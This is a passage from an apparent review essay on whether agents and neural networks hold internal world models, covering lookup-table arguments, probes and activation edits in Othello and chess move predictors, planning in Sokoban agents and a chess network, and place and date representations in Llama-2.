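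They also infer that the activations of any sufficiently general agent must encode a world model, because the agent's policy is a function of its activations. This is true only of the activations for many goals taken together. The transition function is spread across our agent's whole table, and the agent reads only one bit of the table when it receives a goal. That bit contains almost no information about the world.

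### Who does the modelling?

The model comes from the agent, even though the agent makes no predictions. The extraction procedure is the same for every agent and every world that meets the theorem's conditions, and it starts with no information about the probabilities. If we gave the procedure a table written for another world, it would return that world's probabilities. With Thobani's rock and the thermostat of Virgo and colleagues, by contrast, the observer had to supply that information.

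So the information comes from the agent. The observer supplies the theorem's assumptions and the arithmetic that turns a switch at 35 into a probability of about 0.7. The observer also does all the simulating, by chaining the recovered probabilities to predict what a series of actions would do. Thobani's conditions for a real model require predictions that somebody can use, so by those conditions the modelling begins only after the observer has extracted the probabilities.

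Some modelling may also have happened earlier, when somebody filled in the table. A programmer who knew the transition function could calculate all 102,000 bits. The agent would then only repeat the results of someone else's work, as with Aunt Bertha's replies. The more interesting question is whether an agent could learn such a table.

### The argument from size

Our table takes up only about 13 kilobytes because it covers so few goals. The theorem as stated covers far more, since a sub-goal can be defined by any set of state-action pairs. This world has 100 such pairs and therefore 2¹⁰⁰ sets, so a table would need more than 10³⁰ rows just for the goals with a single sub-goal. *When Does External Behaviour Imply Internal Structure?* notes that even a table for adding two numbers of up to ten digits would need 10²⁰ entries, whereas the method that children learn fits in a short program.

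Learning a table by trial and error would also take far too much experience. An agent that treated each of the 102,000 goals as a separate problem and attempted each alternative only 100 times would need about a billion tries. The agents in Richens and colleagues' experiment learned the transition probabilities to within about 0.03 on average from walks of 10,000 steps. A table learner could avoid most of those tries by using the same 50 to settle the bets at all 51 thresholds, but it would then be treating those goals as questions about one probability, which is a step towards a model.

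The same step saves memory. A perfect agent switches only once for each transition, so it can store the number at which it switches instead of the 51 bits.

| What the agent stores | Number of items | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| A first choice for every goal | 102,000 | 102,000 |
| Or a switching point for every transition | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| Directions, needed in either case | 400 | 1,200 |

The numbers in the shorter list, divided by 50, form an approximate transition function. Each number stands for one probability, which the agent uses when it acts. If someone changed a 35 to a 10, the agent would bet on that transition as if its probability were about 0.2. The compressed agent therefore represents and uses these probabilities, at least for bets, while the original table only encoded them. The agent still can't add two of them or chain them together. Compression has produced the contents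 of a predictive model but not the ability to simulate with it. That would take a further program, which would help only with a wider range of goals.

Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, tries to turn the argument from size into a test. Suppose a table stores a code for every input and every output. Let M be the total number of entries, counting inputs and outputs separately, and let f be the number of times a particular item occurs among them. Then, even with the best possible compression,

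length of the table ≥ Σ f × log₂(M/f) bits

where the sum runs over all the different items. If a program correctly answers 1,000 questions, and all the questions and answers are different, the bound is about 21,900 bits. A program of 20,000 bits that does this can't be a table of that kind. Harwood calls this a very weak result, because it rules out one structure without saying which other structure is there.

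The argument from size is weaker still for tables like ours, which need no codes for the inputs because they store the answers in a fixed order and find each one by its position. By Harwood's formula, our table of first choices should take up about 2 million bits, but it takes up 102,000. A reader of the post raised a similar difficulty, and Harwood agreed that ruling out tables in every part of a program means relying only on the number of different outputs. An agent with five actions has only five outputs, so this safer test rules out almost nothing. The argument is sound in general, since no fixed memory can hold separate answers to an unlimited number of unrelated questions, but it doesn't easily give an observer a figure to check an agent against.

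### What has been proved about structure

Even a compact agent can succeed without a model. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) gives the example of a maze without loops. An agent that always keeps to the left-hand wall, a rule that takes one line to write down, will find its way out of any such maze, however large, without a table, a map or a plan.

Altair uses the example to show why a theorem about inner structure has to assume a varied set of worlds. The agent structure problem asks when agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. Agent-like behaviour here means steering the world towards particular outcomes in many different environments. Altair's working idea of agent-like structure has three parts: a world model that improves with observation, a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation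 of the agent's values.

The proposal is to start with all possible policies and discard those that perform badly or whose programs are too long. The length limit is there to remove lookup tables. If struct(π) measures how agent-like the structure of policy π is, from 0 for a lookup table to 1 for an ideal agent, the result Altair hopes for has the form

struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε

where ε depends on how long the policy has run, how far it falls short of ideal performance and how long its program may be. Ideally, ε would shrink towards zero as the run gets longer and the shortfall gets smaller. Someone who knew the size of a machine-learning model and its record could then work out how much agent-like structure it must have. Altair stresses that this is not yet even a conjecture, because several of its terms, including struct, have no definition. Altair would find a disproof just as exciting, and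 allows that there may be a whole class of policies that perform perfectly in the long run with no agent-like structure at all.

Such a theorem would help us predict how a system will behave on new inputs. *Behavior versus Structure* points out that agent-like behaviour on some inputs needn't carry over to others, whereas an agent-like structure would produce it generally. Our table, for example, is perfect on 102,000 goals but fails on the next one.

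Nobody has yet proved a theorem of the kind Altair describes. Harwood and colleagues, who include Altair, present their count of the information in an optimal policy as work on one component of the problem, and they explicitly make no claim about the form an inner model must take. *When Does External Behaviour Imply Internal Structure?*, which came out of the same project as Altair's essay, reasons informally about a small example. One button raises a number and another lowers it, and the agent isn't told which is which. If an agent of limited size always brings the number to the same value, it must remember which button does what. Once it has learned that, it can simply press the raising button when the number is too low and the other when it is too high. So even in a case chosen to be easy, success and limited size imply only that the agent remembers one fact, not that it plans.

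There is also evidence that neural networks of equal size that perform equally well can have very different structures. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull or a butterfly. Each network receives the position of a point and returns its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers used ordinary training to teach other networks with the same architecture to draw the same pictures.

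The bred and trained networks produced the same pictures but worked differently inside. Each network's only input is a position, so the experimenters could display everything a neuron does as a picture. In the bred networks, the neurons divided the image into sensible parts, and changing a single connection in the skull network could open and close the mouth. In the trained networks, the same information was scattered and tangled, and similar changes distorted the whole image. An observer who knew the colour of every point in the finished pictures still could not have told which network was which.

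These networks have no goals and no world to act in, so they are not examples of agents without models. But they give us reason to doubt that limiting an agent's size would rule out such agents, because the tidy and tangled networks had the same number of connections. Kumar and colleagues suspect that larger networks are tangled in the same way and that this makes them generalize less well, but their pictures don't test that.

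## What have probes found in networks trained to predict game moves?

Kumar and colleagues could tell their tidy networks from their tangled ones only by looking inside them. Board games suit this kind of inspection because an experimenter can calculate the exact state of the board after every move and compare it with the network's activity. The best-studied game networks are small language models trained to predict the next move from a list of earlier moves, not to win. They have no goals, so the extraction theorem doesn't apply to them, but they provide unusually clear evidence about what a network learns to represent when it only has to predict.

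*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) trained language models on chess moves, then used prompts in chess notation to test from the models' outputs whether they kept track of the board. Later researchers looked for representations of the board in models' activations.

### How to train and check a probe

The activity of one layer at one point in a game is a list of numbers, which we can call x. To train a probe, an experimenter runs the network on many games, records x after each move, and labels it with the true state of a square, such as "empty". A linear probe has a list of weights w for each label. It multiplies each number in x by the matching weight, adds up the results to get a score, w · x, and converts the scores into probabilities:

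P(label c) = exp(w_c · x) / Σ exp(w_d · x)

where the sum runs over all the labels d. Training adjusts the weights to make the true labels more probable, and leaves the network itself unchanged. The experimenter then tests the probe on games it hasn't seen. A nonlinear probe works in the same way but has an extra layer of its own between x and the scores.

A probe's high score can still be misleading, because a powerful probe might compute the board position from the list of moves, or the network might represent the position without using it to predict moves.

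In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check how much a probe can learn by itself. Their probes used representations from the language model ELMo to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned each word a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by memorizing them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

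| Probe | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real tags, but it could memorize nearly all the random tags. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence than the linear probe's that ELMo represents parts of speech.

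*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible probe simply memorizes each word's tag. Selectivity therefore measures how well a probe memorizes words, and a probe that memorizes badly might still work out grammar. Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to the problem. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns random labels to positions in a chain of reasoning to check that its probes aren't just detecting the position.

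Researchers who study game networks usually train the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights instead, which has learned nothing. If the probe does much better on the trained network, training must have made the board easier to recover.

### The board inside an Othello network

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. If a row reads black, white, white, empty, black can play on the empty square and turn both white discs black. The list of moves still shows that white placed them, so working out the current colours requires tracking captures.

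In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It has eight layers, each with 512 numbers for every move. Its only input was a sequence of 60 symbols, one for each square where a disc can be placed, and included no information that the symbols referred to squares or that some squares were next to each other. After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. For another network, trained on about 110,000 games by human players, the rate was 5.2%.

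Othello has far too many possible move sequences for a network to memorize them all. To test whether the network relied on memorized games, Li and colleagues removed every game with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data and trained again. The new network's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time when tested on sequences it had never seen.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table shows the lowest error in any layer.

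| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on human games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe could not recover the board from the random network, so it evidently relied on something Othello-GPT had learned. This doesn't completely rule out that the probe calculated the colours itself, from moves that training had arranged in a convenient form.

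Li and colleagues edited the network's internal representation of the board to test whether the network used it. To change the colour of one disc, they adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output changed to the other colour. In one example, the next layer changed the disc back to its original colour, probably because it still had access to activity from before the edit. They therefore edited several layers in a row, and got the best results with five.

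If the edited board has N legal moves, the network's top N predictions should be those moves. Li and colleagues counted each illegal move among those predictions, and each legal move missing from them, as an error. Over 1,000 test cases, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors, whereas the unedited network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the edited board. In another 1,000 cases, the edits created boards that no legal game could reach, and the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. No training game could have contained those positions, so this is good evidence that the network predicts moves using the activity that the probe reads.

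Li and colleagues also edited each square in turn to see which affected the network's top prediction. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the network trained on human games, many other squares mattered too, as we would expect if it had learned to imitate people trying to win.

### Mine and yours instead of black and white

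Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probe had failed because of its labels, although the failure had suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form. When they labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy on the same network. With the labels "black" and "white", a linear probe reached only 75%, compared with 62% for always choosing the most common state for that square at that point in the game.

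A calculation explains the difference. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc is black when m and t are equal. A linear probe would need numbers a, b and c such that am + bt + c is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. Adding the expression for the two black cases (m and t both 1, or both −1) gives 2c, so c must be positive. Adding it for the two white cases also gives 2c, so c must also be negative, which is impossible. A network that stores m and t separately therefore has all the information about colour, but no linear probe can read the colour from it.

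The new labels suit the game because the same rules apply to whoever moves next, but the experimenters had to think of them. A probe may therefore fail only because the experimenter chose the wrong labels. The linear probe's success with the new labels also weakens the suspicion that the nonlinear probe had computed the board state rather than reading it from the network.

A linear probe also makes editing much simpler. To turn a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" weights to the activations:

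x′ = x + α × w_mine

where α sets the size of the change. This produced 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the edit, so it worked as well as the earlier method. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" weights, which gave 0.02 errors.

However, the network's internal board doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which probes read the whole board correctly with the earliest layer at which the network had found all the legal moves. In the second half of the game, the moves often came first. This held even when they counted only the squares needed to make each move legal. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so the network may have a shortcut that doesn't require the exact colours. But it doesn't rely only on any such shortcut, because editing its internal board late in the game still changed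 its predictions to match, with an average of 0.11 errors.

### A network that imitates chess players

These edits had worked poorly on the Othello network trained on human games, possibly because people don't play at random or because there were too few games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected there were too few games and trained networks to predict the next character in the written records of 16 million human chess games from a public chess website. The larger network, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 of its games, all had departed from the training data by the tenth turn.

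Karvonen's linear probes assigned one of 13 labels to each square: empty, or one of six types of piece belonging to either player. They were 99.6% accurate on the larger network and 74.7% accurate on a network with random weights. To test whether the network used this information about the board, Karvonen found a piece that it was about to move and subtracted the probe's weights for that piece from the network's activations. The edit raised the share of the network's moves that would be legal on a board without the piece from 41% to 92%. It also made the positions of other pieces less clear, which may explain some of the remaining errors.

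The chess network also represented the players' skill, which isn't shown on the board. Strong and weak players often move differently in the same position, so estimating their skill helps to predict the next move. Chess players have a rating, called Elo, that rises when they win and falls when they lose. A linear probe could tell whether a player was rated below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on a random network.

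Karvonen then changed the network's skill by adding or subtracting the average difference between its activity in strong players' games and in weak players' games. The table shows how often the larger network beat the chess program Stockfish on its lowest setting.

| Starting position | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

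The random moves probably made the players look weak, so the network predicted weak moves for the rest of the game. Because it was predicting what the players would do rather than choosing moves to win, its win rate understated how well it could play.

### One procedure or many local rules?

In 2024, researchers trying to reverse-engineer Othello-GPT found that it uses rules that each apply to only part of the board, whereas a person following a game keeps one board in mind and updates it by the same rule after every move. One neuron, for example, responds if someone has just played on A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It then pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", because the player who has just moved may have captured discs in that row. Three discs in a row don't guarantee a capture, so the rule is sometimes wrong and later layers have to correct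 it.

The researchers found similar rules for choosing moves. Neurons in three of the later layers almost perfectly detected 75% of the 1,036 disc patterns that can make a particular move legal. Other neurons responded mainly to how many moves had been played. The researchers' best guess was that the network had learned many independent rules of thumb, although they couldn't rule out that it had also learned a single procedure.

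One reply is that the network can't update the board one move at a time, as a person would. Nanda and colleagues point out that this would take as many layers as there are moves, up to 60, and Othello-GPT has eight. It also can't pass a finished board on to the next move, because the board is finished only in the later layers, which the early layers at the next move can't access. The network has to work out each board from the whole list of moves, doing many calculations at once. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe could read the board even from an Othello network with a single layer, which can't carry out a long sequence of updates.

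Some readers of the 2024 analysis added that any fast parallel calculation looks like a jumble of local checks when its parts are viewed individually. In a circuit that adds two large numbers, for example, each part compares a few digits, and none seems to be doing addition. Othello-GPT might similarly be carrying out one procedure in parallel if a short description could generate all of its rules. Nobody has found such a description, and the A4 rule counts against this explanation because the network doesn't apply the same rule elsewhere on the board. The researchers also suggested that the network, with 25 million adjustable weights, may simply be large enough to rely on thousands of rules, and that a smaller one might have to learn something more general.

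The local rules are compatible with the editing experiments, which show that the network represents the board and uses that representation. But they cast doubt on whether it has learned the rules of Othello in a general form. A collection of local rules can be almost perfect on ordinary positions and still fail on an unusual combination of discs that no rule covers. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) has since searched automatically for neurons that follow such rules, using decision trees, which describe when a neuron responds through a series of yes-or-no questions about the board. It still describes the network as first updating its representation of the board, then using it to find the legal moves.

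### How much of the accuracy comes from captures?

A random network is a weak standard of comparison, because a probe might do better with a simple summary of the moves than with scrambled activity. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore trained classifiers on a summary that records who placed each disc and how long ago, but leaves out all captures. Those classifiers set what Garg calls the floor. The highest possible accuracy is 1, because the moves determine the board completely. The share of the gap that a probe recovers is

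(probe accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

| Labels | Probe | Accuracy | Floor | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 0.74 | 0.80 | below zero |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.80 | 45% |
| Mine, theirs, empty | Linear | 0.99 | 0.81 | 92% |

The linear probe for black and white was less accurate than a record of who placed each disc, so its 74% accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks captures. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs", however, is strong evidence that it does. Garg's nonlinear probe had less training data than the original one. By the same formula, the original probe's 98.3% accuracy recovers about 91% of the gap.

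Garg's floor excludes captures entirely. A summary that included a few rough rules about captures would do better and leave a smaller gap. This matters for Othello-GPT, which may use rough local rules to work out the discs' colours.

### Do other networks learn the same board?

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They trained two versions of each model on Othello moves, one from scratch and one that had already been trained on ordinary text. When trained on all the random games, every version made an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. Earlier training on text didn't help consistently, and it often made the models worse when they had fewer games to learn from.

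But when the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Yuan and Søgaard take this to mean that the models have trouble planning further ahead. The higher error is hard to reconcile with the first result, because once a model has made a legal move, the second is just another next-move prediction. If the second move were as easy as the first, the error for both together would be below 0.2%.

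Yuan and Søgaard wanted evidence that didn't depend on probes, which can pick up accidental correlations and don't show how a network arranges its information as a whole. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) similarly argues that separate probes for each square ignore the structure that squares and colours share. Instead of probing the models, Yuan and Søgaard compared them with each other. They looked for a matrix W that maps one model's activations, F₁, as closely as possible onto another model's activations for the same games, F₂. They also used a method that learns the matrix without information about which activations correspond. The matched activations were very similar, and the second method reached up to 99% accuracy.

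They consider this much stronger evidence of a shared board than the earlier probes. But they took the activations from the last layer, just before each model predicts a move. All the models had learned to predict legal moves in the same game, so their last layers could be similar because their predictions were, even if each model reached those predictions differently. The editing experiments provide more direct evidence because they change one square and check whether the predictions change accordingly.

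### From the present board to the rules

The probes described so far recover the current board, so they show that the network represents the state of the game, but not that it has a predictive world model. An observer could still use Othello-GPT to find out what a move would do by adding it to the list of moves and probing again. In this sense, the network encodes how moves change the board. But it computes the new board after receiving the move, which doesn't show that it works out a move's consequences before predicting it.

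Nanda and colleagues found one representation that is closer to the game's dynamics. A linear probe could detect which discs the latest move had captured, and removing this information for one disc changed the network's predictions. Compared with the correct predictions for a board on which that disc had not changed colour, the network's predictions contained 1.69 errors before the edit and 0.49 after it. The network therefore represents and uses a change that has just happened, although this edit worked less well than editing the network's representation of the board.

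Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, looked for the rules in Othello-GPT by giving it illegal moves. Each illegal move was on an occupied square, on an empty square where it captured nothing, or on a square that would have been legal for the opponent. Linear probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and the three kinds of illegal move from one another. This is evidence that the network's activity reflects the rules as well as the position of the discs.

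Cao and colleagues also tried to detect illegal moves without training a probe on labelled examples. After an illegal move, the network's activity tended to change less from one move to the next than it had before. A score based on this difference ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best of several methods for separating the activity into simpler features raised this to 75%. But the training games contained no illegal moves, so the change may partly be a response to unfamiliar input. They haven't yet tested whether pushing the activity in the direction linked to breaking a particular rule would make the network predict moves that break it.

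## Do networks trained to win games look ahead?

Othello-GPT was trained only to predict legal moves, so planning would have helped it little. Planning is more useful to a network trained to win, at least in games where a player can't take back an early mistake. If researchers find plans inside such a network, they learn something about how it succeeds that they couldn't learn from its win record alone.

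Most of this research uses Sokoban, a puzzle game set in a walled grid. The player moves up, down, left or right and pushes boxes by walking into them, aiming to get every box onto a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. The levels usually have four boxes and four targets in an area of 8×8 squares. Pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target can block the way to the others. Because some moves are irreversible, the extraction theorem doesn't cover Sokoban.

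### An agent built without a model

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a model-free agent on Sokoban using only reward. The agent gained reward for finishing a level and for each box on a target, and lost a little at every step. The best version of its network has three layers, each with a grid of activity that lines up with the board. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times, in passes called ticks. Its activity carries over from one move to the next.

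After a billion steps of training, the agent solved 99% of levels it had never seen, compared with 84% for an agent with a built-in model of the game in the same setup. When Guez and colleagues made the trained agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level, the extra computation improved its results on harder levels by about 5%. With seven boxes instead of four, its performance fell by only 3.5%.

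A simple lookup table would gain nothing from extra time, so these results are evidence that the agent wasn't using one. But Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by behaviour, and the agent might still have been relying on a complicated set of rules of thumb.

### Reading the agent's next moves

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside an agent of the same design. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained linear probes to answer two questions about each square:

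- From which direction will the agent next step onto it?
- In which direction will the agent next push a box off it?

Each answer is up, down, left, right or never. The answers depend on what the agent does later, so the experimenters could label the squares only after the level ended.

The answer for most squares is "never", so a probe could be accurate without finding any plan. Bush and colleagues therefore used F1 scores. A probe gets a high F1 score for an answer only if it finds most of the squares with that answer and is usually right when it gives that answer. The table shows the average F1 score over the five answers, for probes that read the network's second layer and for probes that read the board.

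| Question | Probe reads | One square | 3×3 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next step | Network | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Agent's next step | Board | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Next push of a box | Network | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Next push of a box | Board | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The network's activity at a single square is nearly enough to read the plan for that square. But the board is a weak baseline, because a linear probe can't work out a route from it. A simple rule that sends each box to the nearest target would be a stricter baseline.

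The agent's plan is more like a set of directions marked across the board than a list of moves. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict which action the agent would take a given number of steps ahead, and the probes did only modestly better when given the network's activity than when given the board.

### How the plan forms

Bush and colleagues read the arrows after every tick and could watch plans develop. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at once, until they met. In one level, the first plan was to push a box down a corridor to a nearby target, which would have cut the agent off from another box. Within a few ticks, the plan had changed to a longer route that left the corridor open. In other levels, the planned routes for two boxes led to the same target until one route changed. The experimenters designed these levels to make the plans easy to see,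 so the levels illustrate the process but don't show how common it is.

They tested thinking time more systematically. When they made the agent wait for five steps in 1,000 levels, its plan came to match its later moves better during the wait. They also built levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that has another box at its far end. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no extra steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10 and three when it was 14. This is what we would expect if a route had to extend backward from the far end before it could affect the first move.

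The agent can also give itself more time to compute. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) noticed that it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step lowers its reward. Most of these circles come at the start of a level, and making the agent wait six steps before its first move removed about 75% of the early ones. When they retrained the agent with the option to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, it often did that instead.

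### Does the agent follow the plan?

To test whether the agent uses the plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the network's activity along the short route, and the weights for the correct direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

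| Edited plan | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 28–34% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4–32% |

Another test is more convincing because the edit helped the agent. In another 200 levels, each with a corridor, the agent always blocked the entrance and failed unless it had time to think. Bush and colleagues edited the second layer so that the plan included a later step into the corridor. The agent then often pushed the box out of the way and solved the level, even though the edit contained nothing about that box. A step planned for later changed what the agent did first, so the agent was using the plan.

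Taufeeque and colleagues got more mixed results on difficult standard levels, where they edited the plan one square at a time. Changing a box's planned direction had the intended effect 49% of the time on average, or 82.5% if they counted a success in any of the three other directions. Changing the agent's own planned direction worked only 7% of the time on average. One reason is that its planned path matters only when the agent isn't pushing a box. When the experimenters stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

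### How the network works out where a box will go

A network could produce a plan without a model if it had learned which routes usually work. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines the network's weights to find out how the network builds its plans.

Each of the three layers has 32 channels, and each channel has one number for every square. Of the 96 channels, 59 store planned movements. A high number in a "right" channel, for example, means a box on that square will go right. When the experimenters erased what these channels had carried over from the previous step, the agent's success rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they erased the other 37 channels.

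The network extends its plan by applying the same small grids of weights, called kernels, at every square. If "right" is active on one square, a kernel activates it on the next square to the right, where the push would take the box. Other kernels extend routes backward from targets or around corners. Walls produce negative activity, which stops a route and can spread back along it, erasing it until another route takes over. In one level, the experimenters made the negative activity at a wall positive, and the network planned a route through the wall.

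These kernels contain part of a transition function, namely where a push takes a box and that walls stop it. The network also uses this information before it acts, which is more than the probes established for Othello-GPT. The 2025 study describes the kernels as "some components of a transition model". It doesn't show that the network could predict the whole next board, or plan for a goal other than getting boxes onto targets.

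The network's design also made this knowledge easier to learn. Its activity is laid out like the board, and it uses the same kernels at every square, so what it learns about a push to the right on one square applies to all of them. Guez and colleagues found that a similar network without this layout solved only 74% of the levels. Five separately trained networks of the same design developed much the same planning mechanism, but a different kind of network might not.

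The network also chooses between plans, but not by estimating the reward for each. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. The later study found that routes do compete, because channels for different directions suppress each other and the strongest wins. However, a route's strength doesn't reflect its length, although longer routes earn less reward. Shorter routes usually win because they connect a box to a target sooner. When the experimenters started the network with two partial routes, each two squares from completion, it chose the one with a total length of 13 over the one with a total length of 7.

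### Changed levels

Bush and colleagues also tested their agent on levels unlike any it had trained on. It still formed routes from boxes to targets when there were five or six boxes, and even when the agent was missing from the board. In some of those levels, though, the plan later disappeared. When a new wall blocked a planned route, the agent found another in all five published examples. When a wall disappeared and opened a shorter route, it switched in only three out of five. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may stop searching once it has completed a route. If so, the failures come from how it plans rather than from a mistake about where a box can go.

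The same problem arises with larger boards. The agent trained on 10×10 boards, including the outer walls, so Taufeeque and colleagues had to replace the final part of its network before testing it on larger ones. It then solved all their zigzag levels up to 15×15 but none that were 16×16 or larger, no matter how much computing time it had. An observer might conclude from this that the agent had learned only how small boards work.

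The network failed on long routes because activity faded as a route got longer. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this in 2025 by multiplying the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2, after which the network solved zigzag levels up to 25×25. This change added no information about boxes or walls, so the unmodified network already had the information it needed about movement but couldn't sustain a long enough plan.

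None of these tests changed what a push does. If a new version of Sokoban required the player to pull boxes, the agent would probably fail, but so would one that planned with a perfect model of the original game and had no way to learn the new rule. Failure would therefore show that the agent hadn't adapted, but it wouldn't show that the agent lacked a model of the original game.

### Future moves in a chess network

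Sokoban's rules are local and a plan can be a set of arrows on a fixed map, whereas in chess each move can change what many other pieces can do, and an opponent moves in between. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a program that normally combines a network that proposes moves with a separate search through possible moves. They asked whether the network looks ahead by itself.

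The experiments used tactical puzzles that the network solves, each with a single best line of play and a first move that is hard to judge without considering later ones. They replaced parts of the network's activity and measured how this affected its choice of first move. Replacing activity at the squares where pieces would land later in the line had an unusually large effect. The network therefore represents future moves in these positions and uses them to choose its current move.

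Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that call for look-ahead, so their result doesn't tell us how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. They also examined only one line of play at a time, and they don't know how the network computes it. They have good evidence that the network uses a plan, but nothing like the Sokoban kernels to show how it represents the effects of a move.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far it looks varies greatly between positions. The paper also found evidence that the network considers several possible lines. This makes it more plausible that the network compares them, but doesn't establish how it would do so.

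A network can also look ahead and still play the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applied Jenner and colleagues' analyses to "forgotten" puzzles, whose solutions the network finds but loses before its final choice. It concludes that the network still looks ahead on these puzzles, but its learned priors, or general preferences for certain moves, override the look-ahead. An observer who saw only the wrong move could easily conclude that the network hadn't looked ahead.

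## Do language models have coherent models of the world they describe?

The networks in the last two sections each learned one small game, and experimenters could check them against the exact state of the board. A language model learns from text about almost everything, so nobody can write down the full state of the world it describes. Researchers have tested language models on facts that are easy to check, such as where cities are, and have trained similar networks on small worlds where they can calculate every right answer.

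### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave place names to Llama-2, a family of language models. They recorded each model's activity at the end of each name and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from it. They also trained probes to predict when historical figures died, when songs, films and books came out, and when a newspaper published its headlines. The table gives the results for the largest model. R² is the share of the variation in unseen examples that the probe accounted for.

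| Names | Number in the dataset | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.89 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.75 |

One objection is that these facts may only be correlations in text. Writers tend to mention neighbouring cities together, and earlier researchers had roughly recovered the relative positions of well-known cities by counting how often their names occur together. The model could therefore have the information without having anything like a map. For example, it might only associate Lyon with France. A probe could then learn France's latitude from its training examples and assign it to every French town, in which case the geography would be in the probe rather than the model.

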